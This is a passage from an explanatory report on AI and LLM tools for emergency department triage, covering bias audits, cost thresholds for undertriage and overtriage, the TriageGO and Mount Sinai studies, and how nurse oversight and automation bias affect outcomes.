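### Good averages, badly served groups

The same arithmetic applies to every group of patients a hospital wants to protect. If a group makes up 5% of arrivals and its members are critical as often as other patients, the hospital needs 200,000 arrivals to show a miss rate below 1% for that group. Few studies can include that many, so a good overall result may hide a high miss rate in one group.

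For example, Heerschap and colleagues ran their two tools on 10,030 emergency visits from an American database and compared the results with the recorded ESI levels. The better tool undertriaged 13.1% of all patients, but 67.1% of those at level 1. It put nearly all of these undertriaged level 1 patients at level 2, so most would still have had fairly prompt care. It also undertriaged 26.3% of patients with sudden neurological problems, twice its overall rate. The tool with fixed rules did worse in both groups and put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or below.

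A model's accuracy can also depend on the patient's age. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, researchers gave an LLM the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was more urgent. When an infant was the sicker of the two, the model was right almost 90% of the time. When an adolescent was sicker than an infant, it was right only half the time, no better than chance. The model seems to have treated younger age itself as a sign of urgency.

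### Changing one detail

Researchers can test whether a detail affects a model unfairly by running the same case twice and changing only that detail. The largest recent test of this kind in emergency triage comes from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the team took records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, one of whom later got worse. Three open-source LLMs had to choose which patient in each pair to treat first. With neutral records, all three did much better than chance at picking the patient who later got worse.

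The team then added one detail at a time to the records. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports that the team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. When the patient who later deteriorated was described as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the models switched to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. They did so in up to 9.5% when the added detail was a history of psychiatric emergencies. These are the highest figures for any model and hospital, and the results varied a lot between models.

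Stigmatising descriptions, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months", also caused more harmful switches than neutral ones, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". The difference appeared every time and ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of these pairs differ in more than tone. One contrasts a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day, and a nurse would want to know which was true. But heroin use is hardly a reason to think a patient can wait more safely, so a model that lowers the patient's priority because of it is still making a mistake.

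The study's main strength is that it judged the models by which of two patients actually got worse, so it did not depend on the triage levels nurses had assigned. But it does not show how many patients would be harmed in practice, because the models did not have to choose among a full waiting room.

Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm in the UT Southwestern study, but other audits found bias. An earlier test of nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, described by Aljohani and colleagues, found differences by race, housing, income and sexual or gender identity that had no medical justification. Lee and colleagues also found biases tied to combinations of sex and race. In the test of ChatGPT Health, race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but NDTV notes that the study was not precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.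 The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that bias depends heavily on the model and the task, so finding no bias in one model is weak evidence that another is unbiased.

Aljohani and colleagues tested whether background facts about a patient change the triage levels that ten open models assign. They added one line of background at a time, such as "uninsured" or a need for an interpreter, to 352 records of children's emergency visits. The prompt told the models to ignore such facts, but one small general-purpose model still changed its triage level 16.0% of the time. After the researchers trained that model on triage cases labeled with nurses' levels, the rate fell to 5.3%. Bigger models and models built for medicine were not reliably better. Some of the added facts, such as a recent hospital stay for the same complaint, could be relevant, so not every change is evidence of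 bias.

The low rate for the trained model is encouraging, but it measures only how an extra line changes the model's output. If nurses undertriaged certain children in the training records, the model could have learned from those children's symptoms to do the same, and this test would not detect it.

### Race and sex by other routes

Removing race from a patient's record does not guarantee equal treatment, because other facts can act as a proxy for it. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such facts on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, using 220 patient records. The model tended to treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. At the same triage level, white patients in the hospital's records were more likely than Black patients to have come by ambulance. Giving extra weight to ambulance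 arrival will therefore favour white patients on average, even if the model is not given anyone's race.

What a hospital should do about this is unclear, because ambulance patients often are sicker, and a model that ignored how people arrived might miss more of them. Zhang's test also used loaded descriptions. The ambulance patient, for instance, had "delays in obtaining transportation", which might itself suggest that the illness had time to get worse.

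Sex bias can be easier to correct. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model to imitate triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, then changed only the patient's sex in 72,444 records. This altered the triage level in 8.4% of cases. Most of these changes cancelled out, but on balance the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent level. In American records the gap was 2.2 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records that didn't mention sex.

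The researchers describe these effects as small and do not claim they prove bias in actual patient care. Removing sex from the record can also remove medically important information. For example, a nurse needs to know if a patient with abdominal pain might be pregnant.

### Compared with nurses

Human triage has the same kinds of bias. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite studies in which women with strokes or abdominal pain waited longer than men and were more often undertriaged. The gap between Black and white patients in the Kaiser study was 18.5%. Zhang cites a larger gap from the same study, 41% between Black men and white women.

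These percentages are relative differences, whereas the 1.1-point gap in Bordeaux is absolute. Nurses in the Kaiser study undertriaged 3.3% of all patients, so an 18.5% increase is roughly 0.6 percentage points. Even in the same units, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the Kaiser study compared real patients, who may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, while the Bordeaux study compared two versions of the same record. No study described here has given nurses and a model the same test of bias on the same patients, so it is unclear which is fairer.

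Bias is easier to find in software than in a nurse, because a hospital can run 10,000 old cases through a model overnight with one word changed in each. But a biased model could affect far more patients than a biased nurse, because it could repeat the same error in every hospital that installs it.

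## What does a triage error cost, and who should choose the trade-off?

Missing a critical patient usually does far more harm than rushing to one who could have waited. A hospital that sets the cut-off at which its software escalates a patient must therefore decide how many needless escalations it would accept to avoid one miss. In a crowded department that number is lower than it first seems, because each patient moved up the queue delays others.

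### From harms to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of being critical. Escalating her, which means treating her as urgent, is needless if she is not critical, and the chance of that is 1 − *p*. Call the harm of a needless escalation C_over and the harm of a miss C_under. The expected harm of escalating her is then (1 − *p*) × C_over, and the expected harm of letting her wait is *p* × C_under. Escalating is the better choice when waiting has the higher expected harm, which happens when

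*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

The rule underlies decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests by the harm their errors cause. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* illustrates it with a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

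The table applies the same reasoning to 10,000 hypothetical arrivals, 300 of them critical. One unit of total harm equals the harm from one needless escalation.

| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Critical patients missed | 45 | 15 |
| Needless escalations | 1,940 | 3,880 |
| Total harm if a miss is 50 times as bad | 4,190 | 4,630 |
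| Total harm if a miss is 100 times as bad | 6,440 | 5,380 |

The cautious setting avoids 30 misses but adds 1,940 needless escalations, or about 65 for each miss avoided. It is better only if a miss is at least about 65 times as bad as a needless escalation. Of the 1,970 extra patients it flags, 30, or 1.5%, are critical. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation would not escalate patients with a risk below 2%, so they would not choose the cautious setting.

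The calculation depends on good calibration. If a model gives patients a 1% risk and 3% of them turn out to be critical, a 2% threshold wrongly leaves the whole group waiting. The calculation also treats all misses alike, but a critical patient placed at level 2 may lose a few minutes, while one placed at level 4 may lose hours. Among Kaiser patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, Sax and colleagues found that nurses had put 46.8% at level 2 and 14.1% at levels 3 to 5.

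Existing triage rules imply similar exchange rates. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* examined the rules for calling out the trauma team at a Swiss hospital. Dropping a rule that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 needless call-outs but missed an additional eight severely injured patients, a ratio of about 32 to 1. Requiring a much deeper loss of consciousness before a call-out would have avoided 28 needless call-outs but missed an additional nine such patients, a ratio of about 3 to 1. A hospital that thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a needless call-out should drop the passenger rule but keep the consciousness rule as it is. If it thinks a miss is 50 times as bad, it should keep both rules.

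### What trauma systems tolerate

Trauma care has gone further than the rest of emergency medicine in setting limits for each error. Paramedics must decide whether to take an injured person to a major trauma centre, often past a nearer hospital. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons wants undertriage to stay below 5% and may accept overtriage of up to 35%, while the Dutch limit for undertriage is 10%. These limits are judgments, and before 2014 the college accepted overtriage of up to 50%.

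Few systems come close to them. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, tested 22 triage tools on the ambulance records of 2,607 injured adults in England. None reached the American targets of 95% sensitivity and 65% to 75% specificity. The most sensitive tool caught 72% of the patients who would have benefited from rapid care at a trauma centre, with a specificity of 76%. To compare the best tools, the researchers calculated

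net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × C_over / C_under,

where prevalence is the share of patients with major trauma, here 3.1%. A tool with a sensitivity of only 37% and a specificity of 95% came out best for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each patient correctly identified. Fuller and colleagues add that earlier economic studies also favour high specificity.

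When a tool misses nearly two-thirds of major trauma patients, those patients still go to an emergency department, and some move to a trauma centre later. A miss does less harm when someone is likely to correct it soon. At the triage desk, too, the harm of wrongly assigning a patient to level 4 depends on how soon someone looks at the patient again. The English test also applied the tools to records alone, and paramedics' own judgment may catch some of the patients a tool misses.

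Actual practice can miss the targets by more than the tools do. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covered 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. Of those with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. The patients with minor injuries who went to a trauma centre were 12.3% of all patients with minor injuries, but 53% of everyone who arrived at the trauma centres directly. Either percentage can be called overtriage, so a hospital that adopts a limit on overtriage has to state which one it means.

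### When needless escalations stop being cheap

INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026), which describes a prototype triage assistant, gives the usual argument for caution, that underestimating a patient's risk can be fatal while overestimating it may only lead to extra tests. This is roughly right in a quiet department, but in a crowded one the extra tests occupy a bed, a nurse and a scanner that another patient is waiting for.

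Suppose the 10,000 arrivals in the table come at 200 a day, and staff can see 60 urgent patients a day promptly. The standard setting flags about 44 patients a day, so all of them get prompt care. The cautious setting flags about 83, so at least 23 have to wait each day, and staff can't use the flag to choose which. Some of those who wait will be critical patients whom the cautious setting identified.

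Escalation can also harm the patient who gets it. Ambulance crews sometimes take people with a suspected major stroke past the nearest hospital to one that can remove the clot. *Prehospital Large-Vessel Occlusion Stroke Detection Scales* notes that this delays treatment for patients who turn out to have a different condition, including treatment with clot-dissolving drugs that the nearer hospital could have given them.

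It is hard to measure how much harm a delay does. The largest studies come from England. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) covers 5.2 million patients admitted to hospital between 2016 and 2018. Their risk of death within 30 days rose steadily between the fifth and twelfth hours in the emergency department. The researchers estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who reached a ward later than six to eight hours after arrival. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (ONS, 2025) covers 6.7 million people not triaged into the most urgent category. Compared with a two-hour stay, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high after six hours and 2.1 times as high after twelve.

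Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of the cautious setting's 1,940 extra needless escalations pushed one admitted patient past the six-to-eight-hour mark. If the delay itself causes the deaths associated with it, about 24 people would die, while staff would recognise 30 more critical patients, some of whom would have survived without the flag. In a department with free beds and idle staff, deaths from delay would be close to zero.

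There are good reasons to doubt that delay causes all of these deaths. Patients with complicated illnesses may wait longer because they need more tests, which would make waiting look deadlier than it is. Bias can also make waiting look safer than it is. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Moulton told Relias Media that proving cause and effect is "very difficult" (*Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients*). Studying a single condition reduces the problem somewhat. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* reports 44% higher 30-day mortality among patients who waited more than four hours for a ward, after adjustment for age,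 other illnesses and time to surgery.

A bigger problem is that most of these studies measure the whole stay or the wait for a ward bed, whereas triage mainly affects the wait to see a clinician. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes* measured the delay before a doctor's first assessment and found no link between that delay and deaths in hospital, even after adjusting for vital signs. This does not show that the delay is harmless, because staff may have recognised the patients who could not wait and seen them sooner.

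The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) estimates that long waits were associated with 15,860 extra deaths in England in 2025. It assumes one extra death for every 72 of the 1.14 million patients who needed admission and spent 12 hours or more in the department, so the estimate depends on that ratio being accurate. The college blames the deaths mainly on a shortage of ward beds, which changing the order in which patients are seen would not fix.

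Overtriage could still make the shortage worse. Sax and colleagues suspect that a high triage level leads doctors to order more tests, which keeps patients in the department longer. The resulting crowding can then cause more crowding. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) found that each hour a patient spent waiting for a medical bed was associated with 2.15 more hours on the ward afterwards, which leaves fewer beds for the next patients. Needless escalation therefore probably does harm in a full department, but nobody has measured that harm well enough to estimate C_over.

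### One mistake in every hospital

The threshold formula gives a miss the same weight whether a nurse or a computer makes it. One reason to give the computer's misses more weight is that they may all affect the same kind of patient.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year, spread over 100 hospitals, have a torn aorta whose only symptom is a numb leg. If each nurse has a 10% chance of missing such a patient, and their errors are independent, nurses will miss about 100. If a different nurse then checks each of those 100, the second nurses will miss about ten. A single model used at every hospital could have an overall error rate no higher than the nurses' and still miss all 1,000. Running the model again would not help, and a patient who tried another hospital would get the same wrong triage level. Comparing hospitals wouldn't expose the problem either, since none would look worse than the rest.

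However, nurses' errors are correlated, because nurses learn from the same handbook and tend to overlook the same things. In the Kaiser study, patients who took insulin or similar diabetes drugs were 30% more likely to be undertriaged, and patients who had recently been in intensive care were 37% more likely. Once someone finds a fault in software, one update can correct it in every hospital, whereas changing what people do is slower and less durable. When Ontario gave its paramedics new trauma rules, undertriage fell immediately by 15.2%, then rose by 2.4% a year.

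INFORMS suggests having language models from different families check one another's work, which would help if the models fail on different patients. None of the studies described here measured how often a triage model repeats the same miss across hospitals. Researchers could run one model on old records from many hospitals and test whether its misses cluster more tightly than the nurses' do. That result is needed to justify giving a software error more weight than a human one.

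### The patients who are waiting now

Most of these worries rest on comparing software with triage that works well, which many patients don't get. In the invented group of 10,000 arrivals, nurses as accurate as those in the Kaiser study would miss 102 critical patients and needlessly escalate 1,610 others. Software at the standard setting would miss 57 fewer critical patients and needlessly escalate 330 more people, or about six extra escalations for each miss avoided. The projection by Ashour and colleagues implies a better rate, three or four. On these numbers, a hospital that thinks a miss is even ten times as bad as a needless escalation should prefer the software.

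If the hospital refuses the software, 57 critical patients in every 10,000 arrivals will wait unnecessarily, and nobody will be able to identify them. A miss by software leaves a record of the decision and a company to blame, while a miss by a nurse looks like ordinary bad luck, even if it happened because the hospital turned down better software and the delay is just as dangerous. Correlated errors could make nurses the better choice, but only if a miss by the software counted for more than about 1.5 times as much as a miss by a nurse. That threshold assumes a nurse's miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, and it rises to about 2.1 if a nurse's miss is 50 times as bad.

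An emergency department that rejects triage software must still choose between patients. Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that any system with finite capacity must sort, and that refusing to sort would favour whoever arrived first or shouted loudest.

The argument is strongest where trained staff are scarce. *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* (Nwadinigwe, Oduoye and colleagues, 2026) reports undertriage rates of 25% to 30% in some hospitals in poorer countries. It also reports that some of these hospitals record vital signs for fewer than a quarter of children. Triage software would lack those measurements too, so it may be hardest to make it work in the places that would gain most from it.

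The argument depends on proof that the software is better in use. The 85% and 80% in the example are invented, and high scores on old records do not guarantee such figures in practice. A convincing study would use the software in live departments and count delays and deaths among all patients, including those it moved down the queue. It would also have to compare the software acting alone with nurses who use it as an aid, because a hospital can benefit from better predictions while still having nurses check them.

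### Who should set the cut-off?

The man considering a biopsy can choose his own threshold because he would bear either harm, whereas in triage the harms fall on different patients. A cautious cut-off benefits a woman with mild chest pain but makes the man behind her wait longer with a painful kidney stone, so neither can fairly decide for both.

Clinical evidence alone can't settle the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, simulated English trauma patients to find which of nine tools gave the best value for money. The answer depended on what the health service would pay for one extra year of life in full health. At about £20,000, near the bottom of the usual English range, the best tool identified 28.4% of severely injured patients and had a specificity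 of 88.6%. At about £30,000, near the top, the best tool identified 87.5% and had a specificity of 62.8%. The simulated injuries and treatments were the same in both cases. The result also depended on the assumed cost of care at a trauma centre.

People who design triage tools often leave this choice unstated. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, an analysis of trauma triage tools, found that the tools had no explicitly defined target for the balance between sensitivity and specificity. A software company that ships a default cut-off makes this choice for every hospital that keeps it. The company is badly placed to choose, because it does not know how crowded each department is and has reason to fear a publicised miss more than a longer queue.

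The hospital, or the health service that runs it, should usually choose the trade-off, because it is responsible for everyone in the queue. Clinicians can estimate what each error does to patients, but patients and the public should have a say in how to weigh one kind of error against the other. The hospital should publish the ratio it chooses so that people can challenge it. It may need more than one ratio. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several British ambulance services revised their trauma triage tools to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and they kept using the new versions afterwards. A hospital could likewise agree in advance on a separate cut-off for its most crowded nights.

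## What does the human in the loop add?

A triage nurse notices things that nobody has typed into a computer, and a good nurse can correct a bad recommendation. But a nurse's approval does not guarantee safer triage. In the main hospital study of AI-assisted triage, some nurses did better than the software alone and others did worse.

### What clinicians say a person contributes

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other emergency medicine organizations want clinicians to keep control. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), approved in July, says that emergency physicians should "retain authority for patient care decisions" and that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical judgment". The version ACEP published in March said "should enhance". In June, the American Medical Association also adopted policies that keep AI under physicians' oversight, according to Physicians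 Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

These positions are about who is in charge, not evidence that patients do better as a result. They also refer to physicians, although a nurse usually assigns the triage level. Staff also have their own interests at stake. *Current Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools by Emergency Physicians* (Sharma, 2026) describes a survey of ACEP members that found growing interest in AI alongside worries about privacy, bias and losing jobs. The survey used a convenience sample, so its respondents may not be typical.

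The first practical reason to keep a person in the loop is that she can see, hear and touch the patient. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* reports that Swedish primary care nurses who had to triage by text message lost what they called the "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. At the hospital desk, a nurse can also feel that a patient's hand is cold and damp, or notice that he can't finish a sentence.

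She can then ask follow-up questions. A young man may blame his sore chest on lifting boxes and mention only when asked that the pain began the night before he lifted them. The two patient-facing tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested got their lowest marks for asking such questions.

A nurse can also reassess people who are waiting. A triage level describes a patient at one moment, and the woman with chest pain may turn grey half an hour later. Software could update her level, but only if someone or some device took new measurements.

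Finally, a person can take responsibility for the decision and explain it to the patient. This argument is weaker if that person doesn't know what they are responsible for. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study in China, found that nurses understood AI's value and risks fairly well but had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when AI does the triage.

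Much of this work is collecting information, which a nurse could do without approving the triage level. She could examine the patient, enter her findings and let the software decide. She could also watch the waiting room with the software's levels already in effect. The case for requiring her approval therefore depends on whether a nurse who has seen the software's recommendation will correct more errors than she introduces.

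### The TriageGO study

TriageGO, a decision-support tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped to develop, is the best-studied example. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* that it uses the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, current medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the risks of critical illness (death in hospital or a need for intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the risk of critical illness or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5.

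The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language. The explanation comes from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it, so the nurse can see which facts raised or lowered the patient's risk. She marks whether she agrees and assigns a triage level herself.

Three emergency departments in one American health system began using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after each start date and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The table uses Levin and colleagues' figures for the same visits.

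| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses reportedly identified 83.1% of critical patients, up from 78.8%, and the time from arrival to a care area reportedly fell from 12 minutes to 8. Nurses also put a smaller share of patients at levels 1 and 2, so they didn't identify more of the critical patients simply by rating more people as urgent.

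The largest change was at the low-urgency end of the scale, where the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose by almost half. Many of these patients could go to a fast-track area instead of waiting for a bed. Lowering a patient's urgency is the riskiest thing triage software can do, and here it brought much of the practical benefit. But a nurse agreed to every one of those levels, so the study can't show what would have happened if the software had assigned them itself.

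The before-and-after design also allows other explanations. The first department started using the tool in May and the last in April, so for both, the "before" period included the winter and the "after" period included the summer. The first department's winter also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, but they could not adjust for causes they had not measured.

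Critically ill patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press account that quotes the paper at length. That difference looks too large for triage alone to explain. A better triage level can shorten the wait for a first assessment, but that wait was already short. A change in the number of free intensive care beds could easily have a bigger effect. The study also did not establish whether patients were healthier in the long run.

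The people who evaluated the tool had ties to its seller. Hinson and Levin report in *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* that Levin is a senior research director at Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company owned by Danaher, and that the US National Science Foundation supported the tool's commercialization. In a companion study, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) report no outside funding. But Levin and Steinhart, who led its data analysis, both listed Beckman Coulter among their affiliations, as did Hinson, who also co-wrote the *NEJM AI* paper. These ties make an independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

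A second American tool, KATE, has a similar record. *AI and triage redesign*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that undertriage of high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9% after Inspira Health introduced KATE in mid-2024. Inspira also created two new nursing roles, one to manage patient flow, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. Nurses using the software still undertriaged about four in ten high-risk patients.

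### What the hospitals gained

Levin and colleagues also calculated what TriageGO was worth to the three departments. Revenue rose from $138.3 million in the 180-day periods before the tool to $153.7 million in the periods after it. Operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs don't depend on the number of patients, but by only $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as an average one.

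The first assumption is closer to how hospitals spend money, because they must staff the emergency department all night whether or not patients arrive. Only the revenue was measured, however, and the researchers assumed the starting margin and the split between fixed and variable costs.

Most of the extra revenue came from 7,795 additional visits, worth about $1,700 each, or some $13 million in total. Levin and colleagues argue that shorter stays made room for these patients. If many of them would have come anyway as the pandemic eased, the hospitals earned much less from the tool.

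Neither estimate depends on employing fewer nurses. A hospital can profit from triage software because patients move through faster, even if a nurse still approves every triage level. This weakens the financial case for autonomy, at least in a department that already has triage nurses.

### When a nurse improves on the software

Nurses varied in how often they followed TriageGO. According to a passage quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, nurses with high agreement rates generally outperformed the software alone, while those with low agreement rates always did worse than the software.

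A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform as well as the software, so a nurse can do better or worse than it only by changing the triage levels it recommends. In the invented example below, three nurses each triage 1,000 patients with software that recommends the right level for 800 of them.

| | Levels changed | Errors corrected | Correct levels made wrong | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
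| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Changes a few | 100 | 60 | 30 | 830 |
| Changes many | 300 | 90 | 150 | 740 |

The remaining changes replace one wrong level with another. The nurse who changes many levels corrects the most errors, but she also introduces more errors than she corrects.

The high-agreement nurses in the study must have resembled the second nurse, since they could only have beaten the software by disagreeing with it at the right moments. The study is the best evidence that human approval can add something, but it is also evidence that approval can do harm, because the software's own level would have been better on average for the low-agreement nurses' patients.

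Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may have done better because those nurses had more skill and could recognise when the software's recommendation was right, not because they agreed with it. If so, telling the other nurses to agree more often would bring their accuracy closer to the software's but not above it.

### Why the Mount Sinai result proves less than it seems

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that nurses add nothing. The researchers asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York to predict whether each adult patient would be admitted. Over two months, 574 nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits, and the researchers compared these with the predictions of a model trained on past visits.

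The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time. The model was correct 85.4% of the time at the cut-off the researchers chose for the main comparison. At that cut-off, it identified 70.8% of admissions, compared with the nurses' 64.8%. At a higher cut-off, the model's accuracy was 86.7%, and adding the nurses' predictions lowered it slightly, to 86.2%.

Accuracy overstates everyone's performance here. The published figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of these patients, so always predicting "no admission" would have been right about 80% of the time. The share of admissions the model correctly predicted shows its advantage more clearly.

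The model's prediction already reflected the nurse's judgment, because its inputs included her triage notes and the ESI level she had assigned, which was among the strongest single predictors. Her yes or no at the end could therefore add only what she had not yet recorded.

The researchers also combined the predictions crudely, counting each as a vote regardless of confidence. A nurse's doubtful "no" counted as much as a confident one, and a 95% probability from the model counted as much as a 51% probability. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident that a patient needed admission. Cameron's team suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai study did not test that arrangement.

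Predicting admission is a different task from triage, because admission depends on whether a patient needs a hospital bed, while a triage level depends on how long the patient can safely wait. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home the same day. A frail man who can no longer manage the stairs may need a bed for a week but can wait three hours for a doctor. The Mount Sinai hospitals admitted only 64.8% of level 1 patients and 38.6% of level 2 patients.

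The errors also have different consequences. After a missed admission, staff request a bed later than they could have, whereas a missed critical patient may deteriorate in the waiting room. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model as a way to plan beds. Robbie Freeman, one of the study's senior authors, says there that the model "isn't about replacing clinicians".

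The two tasks overlap somewhat, since TriageGO uses the chance of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The Mount Sinai result is therefore a reason to doubt that nurses improve the sorting of less urgent patients, but it is little evidence of whether they catch the dangerous errors.

### Accepting too much and ignoring too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Suppose a woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw, and the software proposes level 4. Without the software, the nurse might have thought of a heart attack and chosen level 2. But with twelve people in the queue and a plausible explanation on the screen, the nurse accepts level 4.

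*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* mentions a pilot at a Jordanian hospital where nurses worried about automation bias and about not being able to see how the algorithm worked. It also reports 76% to 92% agreement between AI triage tools and expert nurses in Canada and Australia. That agreement is reassuring only if the nurses chose their triage levels before they saw the software's, because otherwise some of it may be deference.

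Researchers can measure automation bias by giving nurses the same written cases with no advice, with correct advice and with deliberately wrong advice. If nurses do worse with wrong advice than with none, the advice has overridden their own judgment. The TriageGO study could not separate the effects of correct and wrong advice because it compared whole periods before and after the tool was introduced.

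Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. One cause is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop responding to true ones. Staff have reason to become sceptical when most alerts are false, as they were in the tests of Epic's second sepsis model.

The invented group of 10,000 arrivals from the discussion of cut-offs shows how the two failures can work together. At the standard setting, the software flags 2,195 patients, of whom 1,940 (88%) are not critical. It leaves 7,805 patients unflagged, of whom 45 are critical, or about one in 173. A nurse learns from experience that an urgent flag is usually a false alarm and that the absence of a flag is almost always right. Both lessons make undertriage more likely, because they tempt her to downgrade flagged patients and to accept the absence of a flag without checking.

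Better software makes the second problem harder. Suppose a nurse triages 50 patients a shift. The software would miss a critical patient about once in every four or five of her shifts at the standard setting, and about once in thirteen at the cautious setting. She would have to stay alert through hundreds of correct recommendations to catch the next wrong one.

Her review also takes time. If she spent four minutes on each of the 7,805 unflagged patients and caught half of the 45 misses, the hospital would use about 23 hours of nursing time for each critical patient she caught. Much of that time would be necessary anyway, because someone has to measure the vital signs and ask the questions. Approval adds only the time she spends weighing the recommendation, which is a good reason to keep it where a nurse is already present but doesn't justify hiring one just to approve recommendations.

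### What real oversight requires

A nurse needs time to check a recommendation properly. Triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to collect a patient's information and choose a level, according to the interview study. The review that mentions the Jordanian pilot also describes a Chinese department where AI support cut average triage time by 23%. Saving time on typing doesn't weaken the nurse's check, but saving it by looking less at the patient removes that check. A hospital should therefore measure which part of the assessment became shorter.

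The nurse also needs information the software doesn't have. If she sits in a back office and sees only the patient's recorded pulse and complaint, she can catch an obvious error, such as a pulse of 8 instead of 80, but she can't tell that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. An on-screen explanation has the same limit, because it covers only the facts someone entered. Kim and colleagues note that clinicians accept AI advice more readily when they understand the reasons for it. That helps when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation could also make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong triage level.

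One remedy is for the nurse to choose a level before she sees the software's recommendation, then reconsider if the two differ. This takes longer and may annoy experienced staff, so a hospital could require it only for a random sample of patients. The sample would also show how often nurses change their decision after seeing the recommendation, and whether those changes are improvements.

Nurses must be free to override the software in practice as well as in policy. TriageGO's nurses could assign any level, and so could those in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a 2026 study of a different AI triage system. That study also suggests that nurses' sense of risk may partly reflect fear of personal liability. A nurse who lowers a patient from the software's level 2 to level 3 may expect blame if the patient deteriorates, but nobody will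 criticise her for agreeing. She may accept overtriage she could have corrected. A hospital can reduce this pressure by reviewing bad outcomes the same way whether or not the nurse agreed with the software, but it can't by itself change how a court would assign blame.

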